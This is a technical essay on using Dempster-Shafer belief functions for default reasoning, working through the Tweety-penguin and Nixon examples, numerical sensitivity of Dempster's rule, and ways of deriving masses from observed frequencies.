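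In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl welcomed Smets's agreement that blind use of Dempster's rule could be "very dangerous indeed", but they still disagreed about whether the danger counts against the theory. Requiring distinct evidence rules out the wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one. The requirement also relies on the user's judgement, because there is no formal test of distinctness when the masses express opinions instead of known probabilities. In the penguin example, the judgement is easy because the user has already stated that penguins are birds.

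### Deutsch-McLeish's proposal

Deutsch-McLeish also thinks the rules have been combined improperly, and that the mistake is in the set of possibilities. The 0.9 describes birds and the 0.95 describes penguins, but the calculation applies both numbers to penguins. If the 0.9 came from counting birds, it would not show how often penguins fly.

The proposal divides birds into four kinds: flying penguins, non-flying penguins, other flying birds and other non-flying birds. The bird rule puts a mass of 0.9 on the two flying kinds together. The penguin rule puts 0.95 on everything except flying penguins. Ω now contains all four kinds, and Dempster's rule gives:

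| | "Not a flying penguin", 0.95 | Ω, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| **"Flying bird", 0.9** | "other flying bird", 0.855 | "flying bird", 0.045 |
| **Ω, 0.1** | "not a flying penguin", 0.095 | Ω, 0.005 |

No pair is contradictory, so nothing needs rescaling. Belief in "flying bird" is 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.9, as the bird rule requires. "Flying penguin" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.05, which agrees with the penguin rule. A single belief function now contains both rules without weakening either. Deutsch-McLeish uses the belief in "flying bird" when we know only that Tweety is a bird, and the values for sets that involve penguins when we know that Tweety is a penguin.

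But the 0.95 is belief that a bird is not a flying penguin, which is also true of any sparrow. Belief in "non-flying penguin" is 0. To reach a conclusion about Tweety, we would normally use Dempster's conditioning on the fact that Tweety is a penguin. This removes the 0.855 on "other flying bird", moves the 0.045 to "flying penguin" and the 0.095 to "non-flying penguin", and leaves 0.005 uncommitted. After rescaling, the masses are again 0.31, 0.66 and 0.03.

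Deutsch-McLeish acknowledges that conditioning brings back the old result, but argues that it is unjustified here because an interest in penguins is no evidence about whether other birds fly. This is reasonable if the four possibilities are claims about species, and Deutsch-McLeish suggests rewording them as "penguins fly", "other birds fly" and so on. However, possible worlds must exclude each other, and penguins and other birds could both fly. If the possibilities are instead kinds of animal Tweety might be, learning that Tweety is a penguin does exclude "other flying bird". The proposal therefore keeps the two rules consistent but gives no satisfactory way to apply them to an individual.

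An extension of the method covers any two conflicting rules, one for a claim and one against it. The positive rule's mass goes on its conclusion, while the negative rule's mass goes on everything except the case it denies. For example, "Quakers are pacifists" and "Republicans are not pacifists" might both have strength 0.9. The possibilities pair each class with each answer, so "Quaker and pacifist" is one of the cases other than "Republican and pacifist". The evidence for pacifism therefore raises belief in the negative rule's conclusion from 0.9 to 0.99. Combining the results again with Deutsch-McLeish's method gives a belief of about 0.91 that Nixon, who is both a Quaker and a Republican, is not a pacifist, and about 0.08 that he is.

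If we replace "pacifist" with "hawk", meaning a non-pacifist, the Quaker rule becomes the negative one and the numbers swap. The conclusion therefore depends on the wording, although under the ambiguity requirement we should draw no conclusion about Nixon in either case. Deutsch-McLeish presents the extension as a more general solution to problems of conflicting evidence, but warns that how well these suggestions work depends largely on the application.

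### Typical birds

Smets and Hsia's solution builds on their "typical bird" variable, with its mass of 0.9. In the reversible version, for defaults without a prerequisite, we add four statements when we learn about penguins:

- Penguins are certainly birds.
- Penguins are certainly not typical birds.
- Typical penguins certainly do not fly.
- "Typical penguin" has a mass of 0.95.

The second statement corrects the result. In the original calculation, the mass of 0.045 on "flies" came from the case where the bird rule applies and the penguin rule does not. That case now requires a penguin to be a typical bird, so Dempster's rule discards it along with the 0.855. This leaves 0.095 on "does not fly" and 0.005 on Ω. Dividing each by their total of 0.1 gives 0.95 and 0.05, as expected.

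The same step works for exceptions to exceptions. Smets and Hsia imagine a super-penguin, a kind of penguin that flies. It is certainly a penguin but not a typical one, and typical super-penguins certainly fly. "Typical super-penguin" has a mass of 0.99, because even a super-penguin may have a broken wing. Learning that Tweety is a super-penguin gives a belief of 0.99 that it flies. Each new class adds a layer to the network without changing the existing masses.

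The one-way version uses the variable "I learn that it is a bird" to prevent inferences in reverse. The two versions give the same beliefs about flying, but often differ about what kind of animal Tweety is:

| What we know about Tweety | Belief about flying, both versions | Other beliefs, reversible version | Other beliefs, one-way version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Not a penguin, 0.9 | None |
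| A bird | Flies, 0.9 | Not a penguin, 0.9 | None |
| A penguin | Does not fly, 0.95 | Not a super-penguin, 0.95 | None |
| A super-penguin | Flies, 0.99 | None | None |
| A bird that flies | Already known | Not a penguin, 0.995 | None |
| Something that does not fly | Already known | Not a bird, 0.9; not a penguin, 0.9 | None |

The first row shows the main drawback of the reversible version. Before any evidence arrives, it gives a belief of 0.9 that a thing is not a penguin, even though the inputs include no information about how common penguins are. "Typical bird" has a mass of 0.9, and penguins are not typical birds, so the same 0.9 supports "not a penguin". If we became more confident that birds fly and raised the 0.9 to 0.99, we would also become more confident that the next animal we meet is not a penguin, even in a place where penguins are common. Smets and Hsia admit that the result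 might justify rejecting this version.

The one-way version avoids this by adding a variable for penguins. Penguins count as atypical birds only when this variable is true, and learning that Tweety is a penguin makes it true. Without this variable, learning that Tweety is a bird would support "typical bird", and therefore "not a penguin", with mass 0.9. Super-penguins need a similar variable, and whenever it is true, the penguin variable must be true too. The whole example takes twelve variables, compared with seven in the reversible version.

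In both versions, learning that a bird is not a penguin leaves the belief that it flies at 0.9, because there may be other atypical birds. If the user states that penguins are the only exceptions, the belief rises to 1. The user can also remove the link from "typical penguin" to "does not fly". Being a penguin then only exempts a bird from the bird rule, and there is no belief either way about whether it flies.

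### Specificity by hand

Smets and Hsia say that the one-way version satisfies the requirement of specificity, and its results support this. They also test it on Clyde, a circus elephant. The premises are that circus elephants are royal elephants, royal elephants are elephants, elephants are grey, and royal elephants are not grey. The result is that Clyde is not grey, whether or not the network also contains the redundant statement that circus elephants are elephants.

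But in both versions, a person has to declare which classes are atypical. If we delete "penguins are not typical birds" from the reversible version and keep "penguins are birds", the result returns to 0.31, 0.66 and 0.03, so Pearl's observation about the subclass statement still holds. The new statement changes the result, and somebody must write it after noticing that the two rules conflict and deciding which is more specific. Later work by Benferhat and colleagues tries to extract this information from the rules themselves.

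Typicality also has to be specific to a property. Smets and Hsia describe their typical penguin as typical "as far as flying is concerned". If the same "typical bird" variable also supported the default that birds have legs, declaring penguins atypical would remove the reason to believe that they have legs, a problem called inheritance blocking. Smets and Hsia avoid it in an egg-laying example by treating it as certain that all birds lay eggs. For a property with exceptions, the user would need another typicality variable and would have to decide again which subclasses are atypical.

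## Is it arbitrary to put a number on a default?

Smets and Hsia chose the masses of 0.9 and 0.95 in the penguin example to illustrate a calculation and did not derive them from data. Anyone writing rules for a real system would have to find their own numbers. Critics of numerical defaults complain that people do not have the numbers, that many defaults are not about likelihood, and that the conclusions depend on small differences that nobody can justify. Much of the debate was about probabilities, but all three complaints apply to masses too.

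### Does anyone have the numbers?

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted computers to reason about everyday matters in formal logic, considered whether a program should attach a probability to every sentence it stores. They accepted that programs would eventually need to represent statements about probabilities. But they objected that people do not ordinarily have the information to assign the numbers, so a system that required them could not represent what people know. They also found it unclear how to give a general statement a probability that matched how strongly people believe it.

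The second objection has a workable answer for a statement such as "birds fly". In *Default Reasoning as Likelihood Reasoning*, Rich (1983) attaches a number to the rule to express confidence that it holds for any given bird. Confidence that it holds for every bird is usually at the bottom of the scale, because we know of at least one exception. The lack of information is harder to deal with.

The complaint that numbers on defaults are arbitrary was still current in 1984, when a panel at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence discussed whether non-monotonic reasoning should use probabilities. In *Does Probability Have a Place in Non-monotonic Reasoning?*, Ginsberg (1985) reports that some speakers called probabilities unintuitive, unavailable and inappropriate, that others said the opposite, and that neither side gave much support for its view. In *The Universal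 Distribution and Machine Learning*, Solomonoff recalls that at about this time the association voted that probability was irrelevant to artificial intelligence. The following year, a protest group organised a workshop on uncertainty, which became an annual event.

Doyle argues in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction* that experts find it difficult to produce reliable probabilities or scores for their rules. This difficulty is only weak evidence that their reasoning involves no such quantities. A cyclist can lean into a corner at the right angle without being able to state the angle. But a program needs a number that someone can write down, so its builders still face the difficulty Doyle describes.

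*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) blames the complaint on a mistaken definition. If a probability were a ratio of successes to trials, a doctor would need records of many patients with exactly the same symptoms to assign one. Cheeseman instead defines probability as a measure of belief given particular evidence, which exists however little evidence there is. If we know that a die is loaded but not which face it favours, we should give a six a probability of 1/6, just as for a fair die, but we expect to revise the number for the loaded die after seeing some throws.

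With a belief function, we could put all the mass for the loaded die on Ω and avoid choosing 1/6. Ginsberg sees this as an advantage of Dempster-Shafer theory, because it removes the need for initial probabilities. Putting all the mass on Ω is less helpful for a default such as "birds fly", because the rule then never supports any conclusion. For it to support one, we have to decide how strongly.

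### Defaults that are not about likelihood

McCarthy later developed circumscription, a logical method that assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, lists seven uses of non-monotonic reasoning:

| Use | Example | Does it depend on what is likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Convention of communication | If nobody mentions that a bird cannot fly, assume that it can | No |
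| Convention for storing information | If a database does not list a fact of a certain kind, assume that it is false | No |
| Rule of conjecture | A tool that is present is usable for its normal function | Sometimes |
| Policy | The meeting is on Wednesday unless someone decides otherwise | No |
| Short substitute for numerical probabilities | A bird is very unlikely to be flightless, but a penguin is very unlikely to fly | Yes |
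| Reasoning about one's own knowledge | If I had an elder brother, I would know | Arguably |
| Common-sense physics and psychology | A hungry person eats unless something prevents it | Arguably |

The answers for the first five uses come from McCarthy. The answer for a conjecture is "sometimes" because a conjecture may express either what happens in most cases or what happens in a standard case. For the last two uses, a mass could measure something real, such as the chance that nothing prevents a hungry person from eating. Wilson's hidden condition has the same form and does not require listing everything that might interfere.

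To illustrate the convention of communication, McCarthy imagines hiring someone to build a bird cage. If the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, even if they never said the bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and the customer complains about paying for an unnecessary top, a judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have said that the bird couldn't fly. This convention would still work if most caged birds were flightless, but it would be inefficient because most customers would have to say so.

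A mass would misrepresent the policy about the meeting. Suppose we give a mass of 0.95 to "the meeting is on Wednesday" and the same mass to a later announcement that it is on Thursday. Dempster's rule produces a belief of about 0.49 in each day, but under the policy a new decision replaces Wednesday. It would be better to write a rule without exceptions, "if nobody has decided otherwise, the meeting is on Wednesday". Any uncertainty would then be about whether someone has decided otherwise, and we could give that a mass.

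The same sentence can have several of these uses. "Birds fly" may state a convention, describe a typical bird, or report what most birds do. Neufeld and Poole (1988), in *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults*, repeat an example by Jane Nutter in which most birds in springtime are flightless nestlings. "Most birds fly" is then false, but learning that something is a bird still makes it more likely to fly than we thought before. Neufeld and Poole therefore read a → b as the claim that

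P(b | a) > P(b).

If 5% of the animals in some region could fly and 30% of the birds could, "birds fly" would be true in this sense. The reading requires no exact numbers, and someone could test it by observation. It also gives no conclusion about Nixon, since we know only that being a Quaker makes pacifism more likely and being a Republican makes it less likely. But the reading gives only the direction in which to change our belief, so we could never conclude from it that Tweety flies.

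McCarthy's conventions and policies therefore limit which defaults a mass is appropriate for, but they are not a reason to reject one when "birds fly" is used to mean that a bird is likely to fly.

### Two strong rules in conflict

Even when a default is about likelihood, the conclusion can depend on a difference that nobody could defend. Suppose one rule gives a mass of 1 − e₁ to "Nixon is a pacifist" and another gives a mass of 1 − e₂ to "Nixon is not a pacifist". The remainders, e₁ and e₂, stay on Ω. Dempster's rule pairs them as follows:

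| | "Not a pacifist", 1 − e₂ | Ω, e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **"Pacifist", 1 − e₁** | contradiction, (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) | "pacifist", (1 − e₁)e₂ |
| **Ω, e₁** | "not a pacifist", e₁(1 − e₂) | Ω, e₁e₂ |

Discarding the contradiction leaves a total of 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂), which equals e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂. Dividing by this total gives

bel(pacifist) = (1 − e₁)e₂ / (e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂)

bel(not a pacifist) = (1 − e₂)e₁ / (e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂).

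With remainders of 0.1 and 0.05, these formulas give the 0.31 and 0.66 of the penguin example. The next table shows results for other masses.

| Mass of the Quaker rule | Mass of the Republican rule | Belief that Nixon is a pacifist | Belief that he is not | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
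| 0.5 | 0.509 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The masses in the second and fourth rows both differ by 0.009, but only in the second row does this have much effect. The reason is that

bel(pacifist) / bel(not a pacifist) = (1 − e₁)e₂ / [(1 − e₂)e₁],

which is close to e₂/e₁ when both remainders are small. Raising a mass from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it by less than 1%, but it makes the remainder ten times smaller.

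The problem remains even if both rules are made stronger. If both masses approach 1 while e₂/e₁ stays fixed at r, the belief that Nixon is a pacifist approaches r/(1 + r). That is 1/2 if the remainders are equal and 1/11 if e₂ is a tenth of e₁. Setting both masses infinitely close to 1 would therefore still not determine how the remainders compare.

Suppose a program accepts any claim with a belief above 0.9, as users of Ginsberg's system could choose to do. It would conclude that Nixon is not a pacifist from the second row and that he is one from the third. With equal masses it would conclude nothing, which satisfies the ambiguity requirement. Small errors in the masses would not matter here, because neither belief reaches 0.9 until one remainder is about nine times the other. But an error that large is easy to make, because few people could say whether "Quakers are pacifists" fails once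 in a hundred cases or once in a thousand.

Entering a rule twice has an even larger effect. Two copies of the Quaker rule with mass 0.99 have a combined remainder of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Against a single Republican rule of 0.99, this raises the belief that Nixon is a pacifist from 0.50 to 0.99. Dempster's rule requires distinct evidence, so combining two copies misuses it, but this could easily happen in a program if two people contributed the same rule in different words.

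The sensitivity is reasonable if the numbers are right. If two independent witnesses contradict each other, and the first is wrong once in a hundred times and the second once in a thousand, we should strongly favour the second. But the calculation gives the same result whether 0.999 was invented or summarises thousands of observations. The source of the number matters most when rules conflict. If only the Quaker rule applied, increasing its mass from 0.99 to 0.999 would raise the belief by only 0.009.

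### Rich's case for using likelihoods

Rich argues that default reasoning is a form of reasoning about likelihood. For example, most birds fly, so a particular bird probably does. Rich therefore gives each rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true, as in the medical expert system Mycin. "People are mammals" gets 1 because it is a definition, "people can see" gets 0.99, and "Southerners are Democrats" gets 0.8. Any rule with a number strictly between −1 and 1 is a default, so Rich needs no sharp boundary between typical facts and statistical ones.

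Rich gives the Quaker rule 0.99 and the Republican rule 0.8. For someone who is both a Quaker and a Republican, the program accepts the stronger conclusion and subtracts the weaker number from the stronger, which gives "pacifist" a certainty of 0.19. With the same numbers as masses, Dempster's rule would give a belief of about 0.95. For rules of 0.99 and 0.999, subtraction would leave only 0.009, while Dempster's rule gives 0.91. The great sensitivity near 1 therefore comes from how Dempster's rule combines masses, and not every numerical method has it. The comparison also shows that we cannot choose a number for a rule without knowing how the system will combine it with others.

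Rich admits that fine-tuning the numbers can change the outcome, but finds the alternatives worse. In one kind of non-numerical logic, the program chooses arbitrarily between two consistent sets of conclusions. In another, whoever writes the rules has to reword them so that they do not conflict, for example as "most non-Quaker Republicans are not pacifists". In a large system, this means finding every such conflict in advance. With certainty factors, the program detects the conflict itself and always gives the same answer. This is a practical advantage, but it does not justify inferring pacifism from 0.99 and 0.8, because the inference is only as reliable as those two numbers.

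### Priorities in systems without numbers

McCarthy avoids numbers because circumscription still works when we cannot get them or find them inconvenient. Circumscription does not weigh evidence and suits cases where the information permits a snap decision. McCarthy thinks many problems that people treat as a matter of weighing evidence are really of this kind.

But someone still has to make choices when using circumscription. In McCarthy's version of the bird example, things in general do not fly unless they are abnormal in one respect, and birds do fly unless they are abnormal in another. These two rules conflict for a bird, and circumscription alone yields only that the bird is abnormal in one respect or the other. To obtain the usual answer, McCarthy adds an axiom that birds are abnormal in the first respect, and describes it as expressing a preference. A person also has to write the axioms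 that exempt ostriches and penguins from the rule about birds, which have the same function as "penguins are not typical birds" in Smets and Hsia's solution.

Whoever writes the defaults must also specify which concepts the program may reinterpret while it minimises abnormality. If it may change only what flies, the results are sensible. If it may also change what counts as a bird, it infers that the only birds are penguins, canaries and ostriches. If those three classes can vary as well, it infers that there are no birds at all, since that leaves nothing abnormal. McCarthy proposes recording these choices in a separate "policy" database, but calls the idea somewhat unsatisfactory.

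Semantic networks have a similar problem. Some programs resolve conflicts between defaults by following the shortest path. Rich describes Sandy, an ostrich that is also a pet, in a network where pets are tame and birds are not. The path from Sandy through "pet" to "tame" is shorter than the path through "ostrich" and "bird", so the program's answer is that Sandy is tame. If the network instead links Sandy directly to "bird" and inserts the class "rare pet" before "pet", the answer reverses, even though the change adds no information about how tame pets or birds are. Which default takes priority depends on how finely the network's author happened to divide the classes, which is at least as arbitrary as choosing between 0.99 and 0.999.

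### Arbitrary values and arbitrary orders

Arbitrary numbers do no harm if any others in the same order would lead to the same conclusions. This is true of Rich's treatment of subclasses. When a rule about ostriches conflicts with one about birds, the program uses the fact that ostriches are birds to keep the ostrich rule's number without subtracting anything. The more specific rule only needs to have the higher number, so 0.6 and 0.7 would lead to the same conclusion as 0.9 and 0.95.

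Putting the masses in the right order doesn't guarantee the desired conclusion under Dempster's rule. Masses of 0.9 for birds and 0.95 for penguins satisfy Rich's constraint but still leave a belief of 0.31 that Tweety flies. If the penguin rule had a mass of 0.999, the belief would fall to about 0.01. We could therefore get the desired conclusion by choosing a large enough mass, but we would be choosing it because we already knew the answer.

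Ordering the rules by strength is also not enough when several rules support one side. Suppose Nixon also belongs to a peace society whose members are generally pacifists, and the Republican rule, with a mass of 0.999, is stronger than either rule for pacifism. If those two rules have masses of 0.98 and 0.99, their combined remainder is 0.0002 and the belief that Nixon is a pacifist is about 0.83. If they have masses of 0.9 and 0.95, the remainder is 0.005 and the belief is about 0.17. The order of the three rules is the same in both cases.

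Cheeseman makes a related point about methods that only compare probabilities. Knowing which alternative is most probable is enough for someone who must choose one, but someone who may decline to choose also needs to know how probable it is, because the most probable alternative may still be very improbable. A skeptical reasoner may decline to draw either conclusion about Nixon, and so has to know whether either one has enough support.

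When the remainders are far apart, their order decides a conflict between two rules, and their exact values matter less. With remainders of 0.001 and 0.000001, the stronger rule's conclusion has a belief of about 0.999. The belief would still be about 0.98 if each remainder were wrong by a factor of five in the direction that most favours the weaker rule.

That order still needs a source. Specificity is a good one for penguins and birds, because penguins are a subclass of birds and so their rule takes priority. Benferhat and colleagues describe how Pearl's System Z derives such an order from the defaults themselves, without anyone having to say how strong they are. Specificity doesn't order the rules for Quakers and Republicans, because neither class contains the other. If an author ranks one of these rules far above the other without further evidence, the conclusion about Nixon comes entirely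 from that choice.

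## Can observed frequencies supply the masses?

If "birds fly" is a claim about likelihood, the obvious way to find its mass is to count how many birds fly. Ginsberg proposed this in a Stanford report in December 1984 and again in the 1985 paper on whether non-monotonic reasoning should use probabilities. A mass also has to reflect how many birds we counted. Three flying birds out of four and 300 out of 400 give the same frequency, but the larger sample justifies more commitment.

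### Ginsberg's gullibility

Ginsberg converts the results of a test into a range of probabilities. Suppose a rule has an unknown probability p of holding in any given case, and it held in s of t independent trials. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, states that the chance of the observed frequency s/t differing from p by d or more is at most p(1 − p)/(td²). Ginsberg chooses a number g between 0 and 1, the "gullibility", and finds the values of p for which this limit equals g when d is the difference between p and the observed frequency:

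(s/t − p)² = p(1 − p) / (gt).

Collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic equation:

(gt + 1)p² − (2gs + 1)p + gs²/t = 0.

The equation's two solutions are the ends of the range. In Ginsberg's example, s = 3, t = 4 and g = 5/12, so the equation becomes 128p² − 168p + 45 = 0, with solutions 3/8 and 15/16. The lower end, 3/8, is the mass for the rule. The mass against the rule is 1 − 15/16 = 1/16, and the remaining 9/16 is uncommitted.

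With no trials, the range is 0 to 1. With very many, both ends approach s/t. In between, the result depends on g, which is a free choice:

| Trials in which the rule held | g | Mass for | Mass against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 5/12 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 300 of 400 | 5/12 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 300 of 400 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

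The range is a confidence interval. If we repeated the test many times, the range would miss p in at most a fraction g of the repetitions. A gullibility of 5/12 therefore guarantees only that the range will contain p about 58% of the time, although Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose bound and the true figure is usually higher. Setting g to 0.05 would match the 95% that statisticians often use, but that figure is also a convention.

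We can also use the equation to find what observations a given mass would require. If the rule held in all t observed cases, its mass is gt/(1 + gt) and the mass against it is zero. A mass of 0.99 then requires 238 successes in a row when g is 5/12, or 1,980 when g is 0.05. Someone who assigns a default a mass of 0.99 can at least ask whether their experience amounts to that much evidence.

The choice of g matters less when two rules with unbroken records conflict. Suppose we have met 100 Quakers, all pacifists, and 1,000 Republicans, none of them pacifists. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.91 that Nixon is not a pacifist if g is 5/12, and 0.89 if g is 0.05. The remainders are roughly in the ratio of the sample sizes, whatever g is. But this means the Republican rule wins because we have met more Republicans than Quakers.

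Larger samples do not solve the penguin problem either. If they show that 90% of birds fly and 5% of penguins do, the bird rule assigns a mass of 0.9 to flying and 0.1 to not flying, while the penguin rule assigns 0.05 and 0.95. Dempster's rule then gives a belief of 0.32 that Tweety flies, almost the same as with the invented masses. Ginsberg still needs the metarule that sets the bird rule aside.

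### Other estimates from the same data

Statisticians have developed several other ways to build a belief function from a sample. Cuzzolin (2026) surveys them in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, but none of the applications he covers concerns rules with exceptions. Applied to birds, most of the methods produce beliefs about the proportion that fly, so a default conclusion about Tweety requires a further inference from that proportion.

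Dempster's own method makes this step easy. Imagine that every bird carries a hidden number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and flies if its number is no greater than the unknown proportion. If y of n birds fly, the proportion must lie between the y-th and the (y + 1)-th smallest of their numbers. A new bird's number is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps that the old numbers create. In y of these gaps the new bird must fly, in n − y it cannot, and in the one that contains the proportion we cannot tell. The masses are therefore

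y/(n + 1) for, (n − y)/(n + 1) against, and 1/(n + 1) uncommitted.

If three birds out of four fly, Dempster's masses are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. We don't have to choose a gullibility, and if we have a prior distribution, combining it with Dempster's belief function gives the ordinary Bayesian answer. Cuzzolin objects that nobody can observe the hidden numbers and that other hidden mechanisms would fit the same statistical model. In 1982 Shafer argued for a belief function based only on the conviction that the phenomenon is random. With two possible outcomes, such as flying and not flying, exactly one belief function meets Shafer's conditions, and it agrees with Dempster's. This would make the choice of mechanism less arbitrary for a simple default, but Cuzzolin notes that Shafer gave no proofs.

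The likelihood-based method, which Shafer proposed in 1976 and Thierry Denœux later defended, needs no hidden numbers. The plausibility of each possible proportion is the probability of the data under that proportion, divided by the highest probability of the data under any proportion. After three flying birds out of four, the plausibility that half of all birds fly is 0.59, and the belief that more than half fly is 0.41. Denœux showed that this is the least committed belief function that depends only on these probabilities and agrees with Bayesian inference when a prior is available. However, if we split the sample in two and combine the belief functions from each half by Dempster's rule, we do not get the belief function for the whole sample. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018), also by Cuzzolin, reports that this approach led the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld to criticise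 Dempster's rule as a way to combine statistical evidence.

Neither method comes with a guarantee about how often its beliefs will mislead us in small samples, but frequency-calibrated belief functions do. Denœux proposed one in 2006 that starts from confidence intervals for the probabilities of the outcomes. With only two outcomes, it uses the ends of the interval as Ginsberg did. At the chosen level of confidence, its beliefs are more cautious than the true probabilities, and they approach them as the sample grows. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) argues that this kind of calibration is essential because we otherwise have no scale for judging which degrees of belief are large enough to justify a conclusion. A program that accepts every claim with a belief above 0.9 needs such a scale. But *A mathematical characterization of confidence as valid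 belief* (2017) points out that not all belief functions can meet the condition, and someone still has to choose the level of confidence.

If three out of four observed birds fly, the mass for flying is 0.38, 0.09 or 0.6, depending on the method and its settings. The differences shrink as the sample grows, so they matter most for rules we have rarely tested.

### Masses learned by classifiers

Classifiers, programs that learn from examples to assign cases to classes, can also produce masses. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata, 2025) uses fuzzy rules, whose conditions a case can meet to a degree. Each rule assigns some mass to the possible classes and some to "I don't know", and Dempster's rule combines these masses. On 30 real-world datasets, this method classified new cases significantly better than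 voting among the rules or following the single best rule. The "I don't know" mass was larger where training examples were sparse.

In *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) arrange fuzzy rules in a tree where each branch adds a condition. If a case meets a rule's conditions to degree φ, and a fraction p of the rule's training examples belong to a class, the rule gives that class a mass of φp and leaves 1 − φ uncommitted. For example, if 90% of a rule's examples flew, an animal that matches the rule to degree 0.8 gets a mass of 0.72 for flying and 0.08 against, with 0.2 uncommitted. The formula does not include the number of examples, so a perfect match leaves nothing uncommitted even if the rule is based on only five.

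Rules along a branch are nested like "bird" and "penguin", and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez acknowledge that they are not independent evidence. In a deep tree, combining them all drives the uncommitted mass towards zero, so the program combines only the most specific rules, much as Ginsberg's metarule does. In small trees it also combines the general rules, because they correct overconfident specific ones. The method was 2.6 percentage points more accurate on average than the next best rule learner across 30 datasets. It is theoretically guaranteed that a small change in a case produces only a small change in the masses, but this does not show that the masses are right.

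Both programs learn rules with exceptions, in that the training examples of a rule may disagree. Neither paper tests the programs as systems of default reasoning, for example on whether a penguin, which doesn't fly, still inherits the other properties of birds.

### From proportions to defaults

A separate line of work starts from known proportions and uses them to determine which defaults are justified. In *Evaluating Defaults*, Kyburg and Teng complain that people adjust defaults until they produce the desired results, which requires knowing those results in advance. They propose instead to test each default against an acceptable error rate δ. A default is δ-valid if, whatever evidence triggers it, its conclusion is false in at most a fraction δ of the possible situations that fit the evidence and our background knowledge.

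If we know that between 85% and 95% of birds fly, "birds fly" is δ-valid for δ = 0.15. Once we also know that penguins rarely fly, the rule is δ-valid only with the added condition that we don't know the bird to be a penguin. The statistics therefore supply the exception that Smets and Hsia had to write by hand. Choosing δ is like choosing g, and Kyburg and Teng compare δ to the significance level of a statistical test.

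Rules that each have a low error rate can lead to a conclusion that is usually wrong when combined. Suppose there are 100 equally common species of bird. For each species, the rule "a bird is not of this species" is wrong only 1% of the time, but applying 99 of these rules to Tweety would leave only one possible species. Kyburg and Teng apply the rules one at a time, recalculate the error of the remaining rules after each conclusion, and stop when it exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, they rule out 81 species and stop with 19 left. This avoids naming the species, but the combined conclusion, that Tweety belongs to none of the 81, is true of only 19% of birds. Which species they rule out also depends on the order in which they apply the rules.

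*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) interprets "birds typically fly" as "almost all birds fly". Its random-worlds method considers every possible world with N individuals, discards those that conflict with what we know, and treats the rest as equally likely. The degree of belief that Tweety flies is the limit of the fraction of remaining worlds in which Tweety flies, as N grows to infinity and "almost all" approaches "all". If birds are typically warm-blooded and penguins typically do not fly, the method concludes that a yellow penguin is warm-blooded but does not fly, so it handles specificity, irrelevant facts and inheritance in this example.

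It also shows when Dempster's rule is appropriate. Suppose a fraction α of Quakers and a fraction β of Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon is the only person in both groups. The degree of belief that he is a pacifist is

αβ / [αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)],

which is what Dempster's rule gives for masses of α and β in favour, with the rest against. If both fractions are 0.8, the result is 0.94. The formula also holds if the groups share a few members, as long as the overlap is small compared with each of them. Penguins lie wholly inside the class of birds, so the formula does not apply to them. With 90% of birds and 5% of penguins flying, random worlds gives 0.05, where Dempster's rule gave 0.32. Distinctness, which Smets and Hsia left to the user's judgement, here becomes a question about how far two classes overlap, which we can answer by counting.

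If almost all Quakers are pacifists and almost no Republicans are, the method gives no answer, because the result depends on which proportion approaches its limit faster. The earlier calculation likewise depended on the ratio of the two remainders.

The method also cannot infer a population's proportion from a sample, which matters more for the source of the numbers. If we know only that 90% of the birds in a sample fly, the degree of belief that a bird outside the sample flies is 1/2, because the method treats the two groups as unrelated. Bacchus and colleagues therefore still need something like Ginsberg's or Dempster's estimate of the proportion. The answers can also depend on vocabulary. If "white" is the only word for color and we know nothing about an object, the degree of belief that it is white is 1/2. If we divide "not white" into "red" and "blue", the degree of belief falls to 1/3.

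### Choosing the class to count

Tweety belongs to many classes, and each may have its own frequency of flying. The class whose frequency we use is called the reference class. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, recommended choosing the narrowest one for which we have suitable statistics. This works for penguins and birds, but Bacchus and colleagues show that it easily goes wrong. Suppose 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and Eric has jaundice. Eric also belongs to a narrower class, made up of Eric and all the jaundiced patients without hepatitis. Almost nobody in that class has hepatitis, so by Reichenbach's rule Eric probably doesn't either. Henry Kyburg and John Pollock, who both developed Reichenbach's approach, exclude classes formed by joining others with "or". But this also excludes useful statistics, such as the frequency of a genetic disease in two populations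 taken together.

Narrow classes also tend to have small samples. Kyburg and Teng apply a general rule to a subclass if the range for the subclass contains the general range, since we then know less about the subclass and can't show that it differs. Whether this happens can depend on the gullibility g, so g can affect which class we use as well as how large the mass is. Suppose 900 of 1,000 observed birds fly, as do two of the four observed red birds, and we accept an error rate of 20%. With g = 0.05, the range for red birds, 0.04 to 0.96, contains the range for birds, 0.85 to 0.93, so we conclude that a red bird flies. With g = 5/12, it no longer does, since the ranges are 0.19 to 0.81 for red birds and 0.88 to 0.91 for birds, and we conclude nothing.

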